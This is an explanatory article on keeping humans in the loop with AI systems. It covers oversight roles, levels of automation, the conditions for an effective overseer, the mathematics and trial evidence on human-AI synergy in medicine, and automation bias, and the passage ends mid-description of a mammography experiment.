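# Keeping humans in the loop with AI systems and in human-AI teams

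## What it means to keep a human in the loop

Keeping a human in the loop means having a person check, correct or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. Hospitals, banks, employers and armed forces do this because nobody can fully rule out mistakes by AI systems, and because someone has to answer for the result. People also use the phrase loosely for almost any human involvement with AI, from labelling training data to reading a monthly report.

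An example from radiology shows the roles people can have in overseeing an AI tool. A patient with a suspected brain bleed has a CT scan of the head. An AI tool analyses the images, highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of a bleed. A radiologist reviews the images and the tool's output, then decides on the diagnosis and whether the patient needs urgent treatment. Later, a senior radiologist audits such decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in the tool's performance as scanners, patients or protocols change. The example comes from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that twenty researchers from fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and law developed from a 2025 seminar.

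### In, on and over the loop

The radiologist is *in* the loop because the tool's finding does not affect the patient until she has decided on it. A person who checks individual outputs in this way is a reviewer. Suppose instead that the hospital lets the tool page the neurosurgeons automatically when it finds a bleed, while the radiologist watches a screen and can cancel the page. She is then *on* the loop, as a supervisor of a running system. The senior colleague and the safety officer are *over* the loop because they set limits and review results in aggregate, without deciding each case.

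*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes being in the loop from being on the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. A person in the loop is a "gate", so no decision comes out without her, while a person on the loop is a "switch", so the system carries on unless she intervenes. Baum and Laux have no separate category for people over the loop. They treat periodic review as a slower form of being on the loop, along with limits that someone sets beforehand and revises with experience. Neither can stop a decision while the system is making it. For example, a weekly audit of head scans may lead to a better tool, but it comes too late to help a patient scanned earlier that week.

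Labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" apply to individual decisions, so a person can have different roles with the same machine. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. She can at most adjust the sensitivity of the emergency braking in advance.

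Much current software is moving people from being in the loop to being on it, because AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with tools such as file editors or email, act on their own recommendations. Johann Laux described this tendency on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2026 and added that the pace leaves people dependent on further technical tools to see what is going on.

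### Where the phrase comes from

The loop was originally a control engineering circuit in which a sensor measures the state of a machine, a controller works out a correction, an actuator applies it, and the sensor measures again. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points to a drawing by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and co-authors as perhaps one of the earliest to include a person in such a circuit. In the drawing, the machine runs its own sensor-and-actuator loop, and a longer path leads through a human who can monitor, operate or reprogram the machine.

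Aviation and human-factors researchers later wrote about people who had fallen out of the loop. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris used the term for operators who perform poorly because they have lost situation awareness, meaning that they no longer know what a system is doing, what that means and what will happen next. This use of the term is more about information than control, and is close to the everyday sense of asking a colleague to keep you in the loop. In the debate on autonomous weapons, a human is "in the loop" if they must authorise an attack and "on the loop" if they can only call one off. This difference bears directly on whether the use of force is lawful.

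Machine learning added another meaning, in which the human in the loop is often a worker who labels examples for a model to learn from. Wilson and colleagues accept that this is a proper loop, since the feedback returns to the machine, but its purpose is to improve the model, and it doesn't protect against a bad decision today.

Current definitions tend to group different kinds of human involvement together. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* covers guidance, error correction and final decisions in one entry. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to requirements, design, deployment and governance. Because the term is so broad, a supplier can claim to have a human in the loop while revealing almost nothing about what that person does. Wilson and colleagues call this practice humanwashing, after greenwashing.

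They go further and argue that decision systems contain no loop at all, because a decision does not routinely flow back to the sources of the information behind it. This is true of a single head scan, where the diagnosis goes to the surgeons and the tool learns nothing from it. The argument fits less well when someone audits the results and has the tool retrained, and Gaube and colleagues model oversight as a control loop. But this feedback exists only where a hospital has set it up, so the label "human in the loop" is not evidence that it exists.

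### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea machines, described ten levels of automation, a finer scale than in, on and over the loop. In the usual version of their scale, the computer gives no help at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 the computer acts before informing the human. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its program determines that a report is needed at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the human.

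Baum and Laux think such scales measure the degree of automation, whereas their own distinction concerns the person's causal role. Still, their gate becomes a switch exactly between levels 5 and 6. If the person doesn't respond, the system holds off at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second dimension in 2000. They split a task into four stages and pointed out that designers can automate each one to a different degree. The head scan divides up like this:

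| Stage | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff scan the patient; software prepares the image slices | Mostly machine |
| Analysing it | The tool marks suspect regions and scores them; the radiologist reads the same images | Both |
| Deciding | The radiologist settles the diagnosis, with the tool's suggestion in view | Person |
| Acting | The radiologist signs the report and alerts the surgeons | Person |

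The decision is at about level 4 on the ten-level scale, because the tool makes one suggestion and leaves the rest to her. It rises to level 5 if the tool also drafts the report and she only signs it.

In the fuller version of the example, the tool also flags scans for priority in the radiologist's worklist. If the software reorders the queue by itself, that action is at about level 7, and the radiologist can only rearrange the list afterwards. A patient whose bleed the tool missed may then wait behind others without anyone having decided that she should. The hospital could truthfully say that it keeps a human in the loop for every diagnosis, but that claim would not cover this risk.

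### Oversight as a layer of its own

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. Because oversight must be deliberate, catching an error by luck does not count. Somebody must assign the role, train the person who holds it and give the role a place in the organisation. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

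The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. In radiology, the task layer includes reading the scan, the AI tool, the radiologist who uses it, and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer surrounds it and has its own task, staff, rules and sometimes software, such as a log that flags possible misdiagnoses. Oversight takes three forms. Real-time oversight addresses individual outputs before they do harm, as when the radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report. Systemic oversight involves looking for patterns across many cases and changing the tool or the way people work with it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts; for instance, a compliance officer may order retraining.

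In practice, the forms support one another. Suppose the tool flags a harmless calcification as a bleed. The radiologist compares the highlighted region with earlier images and with what she knows of the tool's weak spots, overrides the flag and reports the discrepancy. One such report means little, but the senior radiologist and the safety staff, who review the figures weekly or monthly, may notice that overrides have clustered since a software update. They can then restrict the tool to certain patients or suspend it. Their monitoring can cover every output or only selected samples, as Langer, Dachselt and colleagues point out in *Challenges of Human Oversight*.

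The radiologist here is in both layers, as a user of the tool and as its real-time overseer. Gaube and colleagues allow this because they describe roles, not individuals. Baum and Laux are warier, because they hold that oversight is always corrective and that having to click "approve" on every case does not make a reviewer an overseer. They add that someone who helps run a process may lack the distance to judge it. They read Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, as requiring more than a person's presence in the decision chain. Where one person must hold both roles, they recommend an independent check at a higher level, which the senior radiologist provides here.

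Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. For example, a radiologist reads the images unaided if motion has blurred them. Some systems start the handover themselves through deferral, a rule that passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. The second is error detection, in which the radiologist must recognize that the tool's answer is wrong even though it looks normal. The third is synergy, in which she and the tool together do better than either would alone. To achieve it, she must avoid both overreliance (accepting wrong output) and underreliance (rejecting right output). Synergy is a stricter standard than augmentation, which only requires the human with AI to do better than the human alone.

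The framework so far rests mainly on expert discussion. Its creators filled in their template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and head scans. The hiring example exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. Such exercises can find gaps in a plan, but they can't show whether fewer hospital patients will come to harm.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

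A person can hold every role in an oversight plan and still not prevent any harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four things an overseer must have: access to the relevant knowledge, power to change the outcome, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A fully qualified radiologist could be at her desk and still lack any one of them.

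Knowledge is perhaps the easiest to lose without noticing. Suppose a technical fault keeps a scan from reaching the AI server. No flag appears, and the overseer sees the same screen as she would after an all-clear. If she skims the images because there is no flag, she shows automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or the absence of a warning, against other available evidence. Overseers can also lose access to knowledge over years through deskilling, the loss of a person's own ability to do a task after long use of automation. Sterz and colleagues require the overseer to have sufficient, though not perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help.

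Human overseers lack power over an AI system when the options they appear to have don't work. A radiologist may override a flag in the viewing software, but the original alert has already been sent and the patient is still moved towards surgery. A safety officer may see the error rate climb for a month but have no authority to switch the tool off. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options", and include stop buttons that do not work and overseer input that workplaces ignore by default.

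Self-control here means the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. At the end of a night shift, a radiologist may know what a careful check requires but be too exhausted to do it. Routine can have the same effect on a rested person. After approving dozens of correct outputs in a row, people pay less attention, which is called approval fatigue. Willpower does little to counter the effects of dull work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links self-control to the design of the work, in particular to a stimulating task and some autonomy in doing it.

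The last condition concerns what the overseer is trying to achieve. A radiologist whose department rewards short reporting times has a reason to accept the tool's answer and move on. Paperwork meant to make her more careful can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues warn that if she must justify each override in writing, she may let a doubtful output stand because she cannot easily explain her doubt.

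All four conditions come in degrees. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough, so a hospital would have to decide that for its own wards. They also define moral responsibility by the first three conditions, knowledge, power and self-control. By that definition, an overseer who lacked one of them was not morally responsible for failing to prevent the harm. People in that position seem to feel something similar. In a drone-oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice, compared with those who had one, felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash.

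An employer or a court may judge responsibility differently. Accountability means having to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong, and an organisation can impose it on someone who had little power over the outcome. A duty of care, the legal or professional obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people affected by one's conduct, has its own rules. Sterz and colleagues caution against reading their account of responsibility as a blueprint for the law.

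## When a human and an AI together do better than either alone

Even an overseer who has the knowledge, power, self-control and intentions for the role can make results worse, because any override may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a radiologist reads 80% of head scans correctly on her own, an AI tool reads 90% correctly, and the two together read 86% correctly. This is augmentation, because the pair does better than the radiologist alone, but it is not synergy, because the hospital would have made fewer errors by accepting all of the tool's answers.

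Augmentation is easy when the AI is good. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) points out that a person with a more accurate AI adviser can improve by always following its advice. But then she contributes nothing to the decision, and it is hard to say why she should take part unless there are ethical or legal reasons to involve her. Synergy requires her to depart from the AI's answers in the right cases.

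### How selective a reviewer has to be

Some simple algebra gives the standard that a reviewer must meet. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the AI's wrong answers and spoils a share *f* of its right ones. The final answer is right if the AI was right and she left it alone, or if the AI was wrong and she fixed it. The joint accuracy is therefore

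*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

This is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*d* is greater than *af*, which means that she corrects more answers than she spoils. Rearranging gives

*d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right, and it climbs steeply as the AI improves:

| AI's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases | *d*/*f* must exceed | If she corrects half the errors, she must spoil fewer than |
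|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 270 | 2.7 | 135 of 730 right answers (18.5%) |
| 95% | 50 | 19 | 25 of 950 right answers (2.6%) |
| 99% | 10 | 99 | 5 of 990 right answers (0.5%) |

A reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, a ratio of 10, would raise the accuracy of a 73% system to about 83%. At the same rates, she would lower the accuracy of a 95% system to about 93%, and that of a 99% system to less than 95%. So when a hospital replaces its tool with a more accurate one, a reviewer who improved on the old tool's accuracy can reduce the new one's.

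In the formula, a low *d* means overreliance and a high *f* means underreliance. Telling staff to be more sceptical of a tool may well raise both, so the advice helps only if *d* rises enough to make up for the extra correct answers that staff spoil. Correcting an error can also take more than spotting it. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but a doctor who rightly doubts one diagnosis among dozens still has to find the correct one.

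If a person ignores the AI and judges every case herself, the pair's accuracy is her own, so it exceeds the AI's only if she is the better judge. A person who is less accurate than the AI can still improve on it, but only by choosing well when to override it. If she is more accurate than the AI, synergy requires the pair to beat her own accuracy as well as the AI's.

### What the experiments found

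Most combinations of a human and an AI have not done better than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which had measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare scores on different scales, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

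People with AI did clearly better than people without it (*g* = 0.64 for augmentation). However, the combinations did worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI (*g* = −0.23 for synergy, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This second result depended heavily on which was better alone. Combining them brought a gain of 0.46 over the better of the two when the human was better, and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was.

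One of the pooled experiments used the same design for two tasks, showing participants each item with a prediction from an AI that was 73% accurate. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every prediction. In classifying images of birds, however, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. This is synergy, because people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone.

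By the formula, the bird participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to get from 73% to 90%, even if they spoiled none of its right answers. The hotel participants must have spoiled at least 5% of its right answers to fall from 73% to 69%, and more if they corrected any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Their hypothesis fits both cases, but they did not test it.

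The synergy effect also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. It was −0.27 for decisions, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 for creation tasks such as writing or making images, though with only 34 results for creation tasks, the confidence interval included zero. Someone creating a document with AI may supply the idea and leave the routine passages to the machine, whereas in most of the decision experiments the human and the AI each made the whole decision and the human made the final choice.

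#### The 2026 update on generative AI

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly involved older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies. Their data release of October 26, 2026 covers 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers. Augmentation was 0.53 and synergy was −0.35, the same pattern as in 2024. But the synergy figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because almost nine in ten experiments did not test the AI alone and so can't be used to tell whether the human improved on it.

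The two synergy figures do not establish that people have become worse at working with AI, because the confidence intervals overlap, the tasks differ, and the newer figure shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. A stronger AI also raises the baseline the team has to beat. If people do not get better at spotting its mistakes at the same pace, the team's shortfall will grow even when its absolute performance improves.

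In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, and they advised researchers to put less effort into studying them. In the newer data, they found more augmentation where the AI explained its answer, but reported no such link with synergy. These findings could both be right if explanations persuade people to accept more of an accurate AI's answers, which would bring them closer to the AI's level but not past it.

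The earlier analysis included only three experiments that assigned the human and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, which was compatible with anything from a sizeable loss to a large gain. In the 2026 data, dividing tasks was associated with more augmentation and more synergy. Dividing a task this way at least partly avoids the override problem, because the person no longer second-guesses the AI on work the AI does better.

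This finding is promising but not conclusive. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each characteristic separately without correcting for the number of tests, and when researchers test many characteristics, a result like the link with synergy (*p* = 0.031) can arise by chance. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as having more creative tasks or more skilled participants. In both analyses, more than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling error, so the pooled averages are a poor guide to what will happen in any one hospital or bank.

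AI agents searched for the 2026 papers, screened them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second agent, built on another company's model, re-examined its own samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the second agent's check would miss any mistake that both models made.

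### What a person can add

Shared mistakes also limit how much a human reviewer can help. If she misreads exactly the same scans as the AI, she cannot correct any of its errors, however accurate she is on the rest. The two can do better together than either alone only if she misreads different scans or has information that the AI lacks.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much people's errors overlap with those of AI systems. They had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort the same noisy photographs into 16 categories. Nearly all the people misclassified some pictures that hardly any of the networks got wrong, and the reverse happened with other pictures. In a statistical model of the answers and confidence scores, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and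 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

Because of this lower correlation, adding a network to a person could help more than adding a second person, even when the network was less accurate. Likewise, adding a person to a network could help more than adding a second network, even when both networks were more accurate than the person. But this happened only within a fairly narrow band where human and machine accuracy were close. The band would be wider if their errors were completely uncorrelated, but even then, independence could not make up for a large enough gap in accuracy.

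These results do not carry over directly to a reviewer. Steyvers and colleagues defined complementarity as beating a pair of humans and a pair of machines, a different test from synergy. They also combined the answers with a formula that gave more weight to whichever party was more confident, so nobody had to decide whether to override anything. At the highest level of image noise, the pairs got 64% right when the formula used only their answers and 75% when it also used both confidence scores and corrected for each party's typical errors. This weighting depends on people and machines being more confident when they are more likely to be right, which is known as calibration. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) lists calibration as one of two key conditions for a team to outperform both its members.

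#### Information the model lacks

A doctor can talk to the patient, notice that he looks ill, or learn that he takes blood thinners. If the algorithm lacks this information, her judgment may add something useful even when her decisions are less accurate overall than the algorithm's. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for whether experts draw on information the algorithm lacks, and applied it to emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut.

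Doctors often assess these patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for pulse, blood pressure, haemoglobin and other factors. The researchers used urgent treatment, death or readmission within 30 days to judge which of 3,617 patients had needed to be in hospital. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients and were right about 55% of them. A simple rule of admitting everyone who scored above 1 was right 60% of the time and identified 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99%.

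The score was more accurate than the doctors, but the researchers also tested whether the doctors knew anything useful beyond the score's nine inputs. They formed pairs of patients who were identical on all nine and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors knew nothing more, their decisions would be statistically independent of the outcomes, given the inputs, and a swap should improve the results about as often as it worsened them. In 1,000 such pairs, however, swapping would have made the results worse in 42 and better in only 2, so the doctors could distinguish between patients whose inputs to the score were identical.

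No algorithm limited to those nine inputs could fully replace the doctors' judgment. A system that also used the medication list might close part of the gap, so a hospital would have to repeat the test whenever its tool gained access to new data. The test shows only that useful information exists. The doctors in this study had that information but still decided less accurately than the rule, because a great deal of noise or caution also affected their decisions.

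Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, went on to show how to extract the useful part of human judgment. Their method sorts cases into groups within which no model of a chosen type can do better than giving every case the same prediction. It then checks whether the human's predictions vary with the outcome within each group. The final prediction weights the human's prediction by how informative it has been in that group, and ignores it if the two don't vary together. The researchers proved that this reduces the squared prediction error by at least four times the squared covariance between the human's predictions and the outcomes, apart from a small approximation term.

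In a study of chest X-ray diagnosis, including the diagnosis of a partly or fully collapsed lung, the algorithms were at least as good as the radiologists on average. But human judgment improved the prediction for nearly 30% of patients, and the study's method could identify these patients in advance. A hospital could use the method to ask for human judgment where it helps and leave the other cases to the algorithm. To do this, it would need past cases with known outcomes, and it would have to trust a formula for how much a doctor's opinion counts.

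### Trials with doctors

Few hospitals combine opinions by formula. Usually a doctor has access to a chatbot and makes her own decision. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested this arrangement in late 2023 in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 US doctors up to six difficult cases drawn from real patients. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored both the reasoning and the final diagnoses. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

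The trial is weaker evidence that doctors get in the way of good AI than many people took it to be. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of such research, notes that the confidence interval of −4 to 8 percentage points rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but leaves room for a modest one. The comparison with GPT-4 alone was also uneven, since the researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds while the doctors wrote their own. Poor prompting or doctors' attachment to their first impressions may explain the gap, but the trial tested neither explanation.

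A follow-up study, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), changed how doctors and the AI worked together. It used a version of GPT-4 built to assess each case itself, compare its assessment with the doctor's, and set out where they agreed and disagreed. Seventy doctors took part. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 82% after seeing the AI's. The baseline without AI was 75%, which came from the second group's initial answers, not from a separate control group.

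This was augmentation again. Neither group of doctors surpassed the AI alone, which scored 87% according to the results section and 90% according to the abstract. The transcripts also contained signs that the doctor's answers influenced the AI's supposedly independent assessment when the AI received them first. If so, the second opinion lost some of the independence that makes it valuable. A designer can avoid this by having the AI complete its assessment before it receives the doctor's.

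With a newer model and harder cases, doctors gained more from using AI but fell further short of the AI's accuracy alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, gave up to three possible diagnoses for each complex case. They listed the correct diagnosis in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with suggestions from GPT-5. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%.

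The trial recorded the doctors' answers before and after they saw GPT-5's suggestion. In 178 cases, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctor switched to a correct answer in 85 of these cases and stayed wrong in 93. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. Overreliance was therefore rare, and underreliance caused most of the lost accuracy. The formula for joint accuracy implies that these doctors rejected at least a quarter of GPT-5's right answers.

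Training may narrow this gap. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors first took a course in using AI. They scored 71.4% with a language model, against 42.6% for those without one. But a doctor who learns to accept more suggestions will also accept more of the wrong ones, and trials with few misleading suggestions can't show how many errors that would cause.

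All these doctors worked on written cases. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics, where it commented on the notes of clinical officers, who provide much of the primary care there. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the system and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the system but was not statistically significant. The trial had no AI-only group, so it could not test for synergy.

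The study shows that clinicians at work also pass over good advice. An expert panel examined 1,000 of the system's most serious alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 alerts in full and 573 in part, and disregarded 232. The panel considered their decision unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians who used the system still recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, but there was no measurable drop in treatment failures.

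### What accuracy leaves out

An AI's greater accuracy may not be reason enough to remove people from a decision, because these studies mostly count errors, and some errors do more harm than others. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this for settings such as radiology and bail, where it may be worth including a human who prevents a few very harmful errors even if she lowers average accuracy.

The override condition can take account of this. If each AI error that the reviewer corrects would have done *C* times as much harm as each error she introduces, *d*/*f* only has to exceed *a*/(1 − *a*) divided by *C*. Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time and a missed brain bleed does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. The required ratio then falls from 99 to about 1. This lower ratio no longer applies if the reviewer mostly corrects trivial errors, or if some of the errors she introduces are themselves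 missed bleeds.

Accuracy alone can be misleading. In the study of bleeding patients by Alur, Laine and colleagues, the most accurate rule was to admit only those who scored above 7. It was right 79% of the time, far more often than the doctors, but it would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed to be in hospital, compared with about 1% for the doctors. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been almost as safe as the doctors' decisions, with fewer admissions. A hospital worried about rare but disastrous errors should therefore consider a lower admission threshold before assuming that only a human can prevent them.

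A human reviewer may prevent rare, catastrophic harms, but whether this happens is mostly unknown, and these trials are too small to show it. In the Kenyan trial there were 33 hospitalisations and deaths among more than 9,000 patients, and the trial's reviewers attributed none of them to the system. Agweyu and colleagues report that it would take more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events. A study with a few dozen doctors and six written cases cannot detect them.

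Other reasons for involving a person do not depend on such evidence. Whether a frail patient with a brain bleed should have surgery depends partly on what he wants from the time he has left, so no test set contains the right answer. People may also reasonably insist that whoever makes a decision be able to explain it and answer for it. Alur, Laine and colleagues say there are often normative reasons to prefer human decision makers, and caution against reading their test as a recommendation to automate.

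These reasons can justify keeping a reviewer who makes the results less accurate. But with a 95% accurate AI, the reviewer who corrects half of the errors and spoils 5% of the right answers adds about 22 errors per 1,000 cases. A hospital may decide that accountability justifies those extra errors, but the harm falls on the patients who receive the wrong diagnosis, and the hospital can't weigh that harm on their behalf without measuring how the AI performs alone.

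## Why reviewers miss the machine's errors

A reviewer may let half of an AI's errors through for either of two reasons. She may be unable to tell those wrong outputs from right ones, or she may doubt them but not enough to object. If she reviews medical scans, for example, better training in reading them might help with the first problem but would do little for the second. Signal detection theory provides a way to measure the two problems separately.

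### Review as signal detection

A reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each output. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but the ranges overlap because some wrong outputs look normal and some right ones look odd. She objects when her suspicion passes her threshold. Her hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong outputs she objects to, and her false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of right outputs she objects to. These are close to *d* and *f* in the formula for joint accuracy, but an objection doesn't always change the answer. She may spot an error without knowing how to correct it, or doubt a right answer and keep it after a second look.

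Her sensitivity is the distance between her average suspicion of wrong outputs and her average suspicion of right ones. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both cases, then

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A sensitivity of zero means that she objects to right and wrong outputs equally often, so her objections carry no information.

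Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs and 1% of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors and objects to 5% of the right outputs. She then stops 60 errors, lets 40 pass and raises 495 needless objections. Only 60 of her 555 objections are justified, or about one in nine. Her sensitivity is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9, and as long as it stays there she can catch more errors only by objecting to more right outputs:

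| Her threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | Needless objections | Justified objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 10 | about 2,660 | 1 in 31 |
| As in the example | 60 | 40 | 495 | 1 in 9 |
| High | 25 | 75 | about 50 | 1 in 3 |

Telling the reviewer to be more careful mostly makes her object more often, to right outputs as well as wrong ones, which moves her up this table. To catch 90 errors while still objecting to only 5% of the right outputs, she would need a sensitivity of 2.9, which would probably require more time per case, more skill or better information.

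A hospital that only counts overrides can't tell where its reviewers are in the table. If overrides fall by half over a year, the tool may have improved, the reviewers may have raised their thresholds, or they may have become worse at spotting errors. To find out, the hospital has to know how many of the outputs that reviewers didn't override were wrong.

### Rare errors and long shifts

Reviewers can miss more errors simply because errors have become rarer. If a reviewer wants to do as little harm as possible, she should object when her degree of suspicion is at least *k* times as likely with a wrong output as with a right one, where

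*k* = (1 − *p*)/*p* × (harm of a needless objection / harm of a missed error)

and *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong. Suppose she considers both mistakes equally harmful. When half of all outputs are wrong, *k* is 1, and with a sensitivity of 1.9 she catches 83% of the errors. When 10% are wrong, *k* rises to 9 and she catches 42%. At 1%, *k* is 99 and she catches 7%. Her eyesight, skill and effort are the same in all three cases. She has only adjusted to the fact that a suspicious-looking output is now far more likely to be a right one that happens to look odd.

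By her own standard, she is right to do this. At the 1% error rate she makes about 97 mistakes in 10,000 outputs, nearly all of them missed errors, whereas the reviewer in the example makes 535. The example's threshold makes sense only if a missed error does about 26 times as much harm as a needless objection. That may well be true of a brain bleed. But the reviewer's daily experience encourages her to object less, because eight out of nine objections are needless and take up her time, while she may never hear about the errors she missed.

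When a tool makes fewer errors, reviewers are more likely to miss each one that remains. Psychologists call this drop in hit rate for rare targets the prevalence effect. The calculation shows how even a perfectly rational reviewer would produce it, and real reviewers may also search less thoroughly when they rarely find anything.

People who watch for rare events also tend to detect fewer of them the longer they watch, which human-factors researchers call the vigilance decrement. Suppose the reviewer's sensitivity falls from 1.9 to 1.4 during a shift and she still objects to 5% of the correct outputs. Her hit rate then falls from 60% to 40%. She may instead just become less willing to object. Her false alarms then fall too, and her work may look better to a manager who counts complaints.

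A reviewer has little reason to stay alert on an ordinary working day. If she checks 200 outputs a day at a 1% error rate and catches 60% of the errors, she will find none on about three days in ten, and she will raise about ten needless objections on a typical day. People who approve permission prompts from AI agents face a similar routine. Langer and colleagues record that experts at the 2025 seminar on oversight called problems of attention, workload and bias "old human factors wine in a new bottle".

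### How the machine's answer changes the search

The AI's answer can also affect where a reviewer looks and how she interprets the evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that can result. In an omission error, the reviewer overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, she acts on a wrong recommendation without considering information that contradicts it.

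A radiologist who skims a head scan that the AI didn't flag and misses a bleed makes an omission error. She may never have looked at the part of the image that showed it. If she accepts the AI's flag on a harmless calcification, she makes a commission error, which she could have corrected by checking an earlier scan.

Skitka and colleagues concluded from 1990s experiments on automated aids that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think carefully about what they already have. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, applies this conclusion to hospitals and cites examples of commission errors, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice. In one study, clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. As a result, one patient in ten received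 unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. In another study, wrong alerts in prescribing software increased the total number of prescribing errors.

Checking also takes effort, and people do less of it when it is harder. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users defer more to an AI as its output gets harder to verify. Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found more overreliance under time pressure and in complex tasks. This is a problem for review processes, because complex cases are often the ones where an organisation most wants a second opinion.

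### Doctors who received wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias directly by deliberately giving people wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious the findings are. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

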